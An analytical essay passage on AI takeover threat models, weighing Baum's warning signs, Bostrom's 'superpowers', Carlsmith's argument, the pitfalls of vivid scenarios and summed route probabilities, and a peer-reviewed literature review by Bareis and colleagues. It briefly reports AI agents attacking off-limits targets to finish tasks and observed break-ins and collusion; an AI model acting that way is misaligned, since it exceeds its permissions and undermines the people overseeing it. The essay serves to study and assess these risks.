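Baum's conclusion was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer describes the best models. Their hacking ability has changed most. He said models would have to go from useful tools to carrying out attacks by themselves, and they now do. He also cited a projection that developers would run out of high-quality training text by 2026, which might have slowed progress, but AI has kept improving quickly.

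The evidence on goals, Baum's seventh characteristic, is mixed. Agents have attacked off-limits targets, but usually to finish a task, and none has shown a lasting wish for power.

Baum advised governments to watch for increases in these abilities and, if they appeared, to consider stronger measures, including halting further development until people had dealt with the danger. Several of his warning signs have now appeared. But he criticised one such measure, Yudkowsky's proposal to enforce a worldwide ban by bombing data centres if necessary, because it could start a nuclear war.

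His method may also understate the danger from less demanding routes. Bostrom proposed the six superpowers mainly for a single AI that takes over quickly. An AI that people put in charge of weapons doesn't need to excel at all six. If Carlsmith is right, *P*<sub>K</sub> can rise along with *P*<sub>T</sub>, because an AI with better odds has more reason to try.

### Vivid stories and long lists

People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each detail makes it less likely. "An AI bribes a technician in Rotterdam who has gambling debts" is easier to picture than "an AI bribes a technician", but it can't be more probable. A catalogue of takeover routes contains many such detailed stories, so it may leave readers more worried than the evidence justifies.

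Adding more routes to a list can also raise the estimate without any new evidence about AI. If someone thinks of 20 routes, gives each a 2% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that at least one works comes to 33%. Many of the 20 would probably be versions of the same plan, and 2% may just be the lowest figure the person felt comfortable giving. A new route should raise the estimate only if there is evidence that it could work in circumstances where the others would fail.

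In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticize the academic literature more broadly. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and found 233 articles. After removing duplicates and articles that didn't fit, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers focused on AI and existential risk. At least two of the three read each paper.

Bareis and colleagues found bold claims that often had little support. Many papers moved from today's AI to a vaguely defined general intelligence, and some assumed that machines would become conscious without explaining how. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. They recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcomes and more to who owns AI and how people use it now.

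They are especially critical of probability figures, which they think give guesses an air of precision. Their examples include the speculation, in a paper Goldstein co-wrote, that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. In *AI Survival Stories*, he and his colleagues suggest at least 5%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a hundredfold difference between papers that share an author is a good reason not to take either too literally. The same caution applies to the invented percentages above, which can show how routes combine but not how likely any route is.

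In their review, Bareis and colleagues don't count how many claims lacked support, and their search ended before the experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026. They also left out blogs, books and reports that weren't peer-reviewed, although they say such work dominates the debate. Some of that work, including Epoch AI's counts of chips and Cotra and Lee's argument about robots, does examine material constraints. The review's criticism is strongest against claims about what a future superintelligence would do, and weaker against claims about break-ins and collusion, because researchers have now observed both.

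### What researchers expect

Expert opinion does little to settle which route is most likely. Several of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed cite a survey by Grace and others, in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. That estimate is about when AI might reach human level, not how it might take over afterwards. Baum cites a 2021 study by Cremer, who found experts divided on whether deep learning, the method behind today's language models, can handle every type of intelligence. People who disagree about that will probably also disagree about whether the technological route will ever become possible.

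Baum doubts that anyone is an expert on the probability of takeover by language models, and he advises researchers to consider whether a survey on such questions is worth doing. Asking many people doesn't help much if none of them knows the answer. Surveys might be more useful if they covered smaller questions that people can later check, such as whether a model will evade a skilled security team by a given date.
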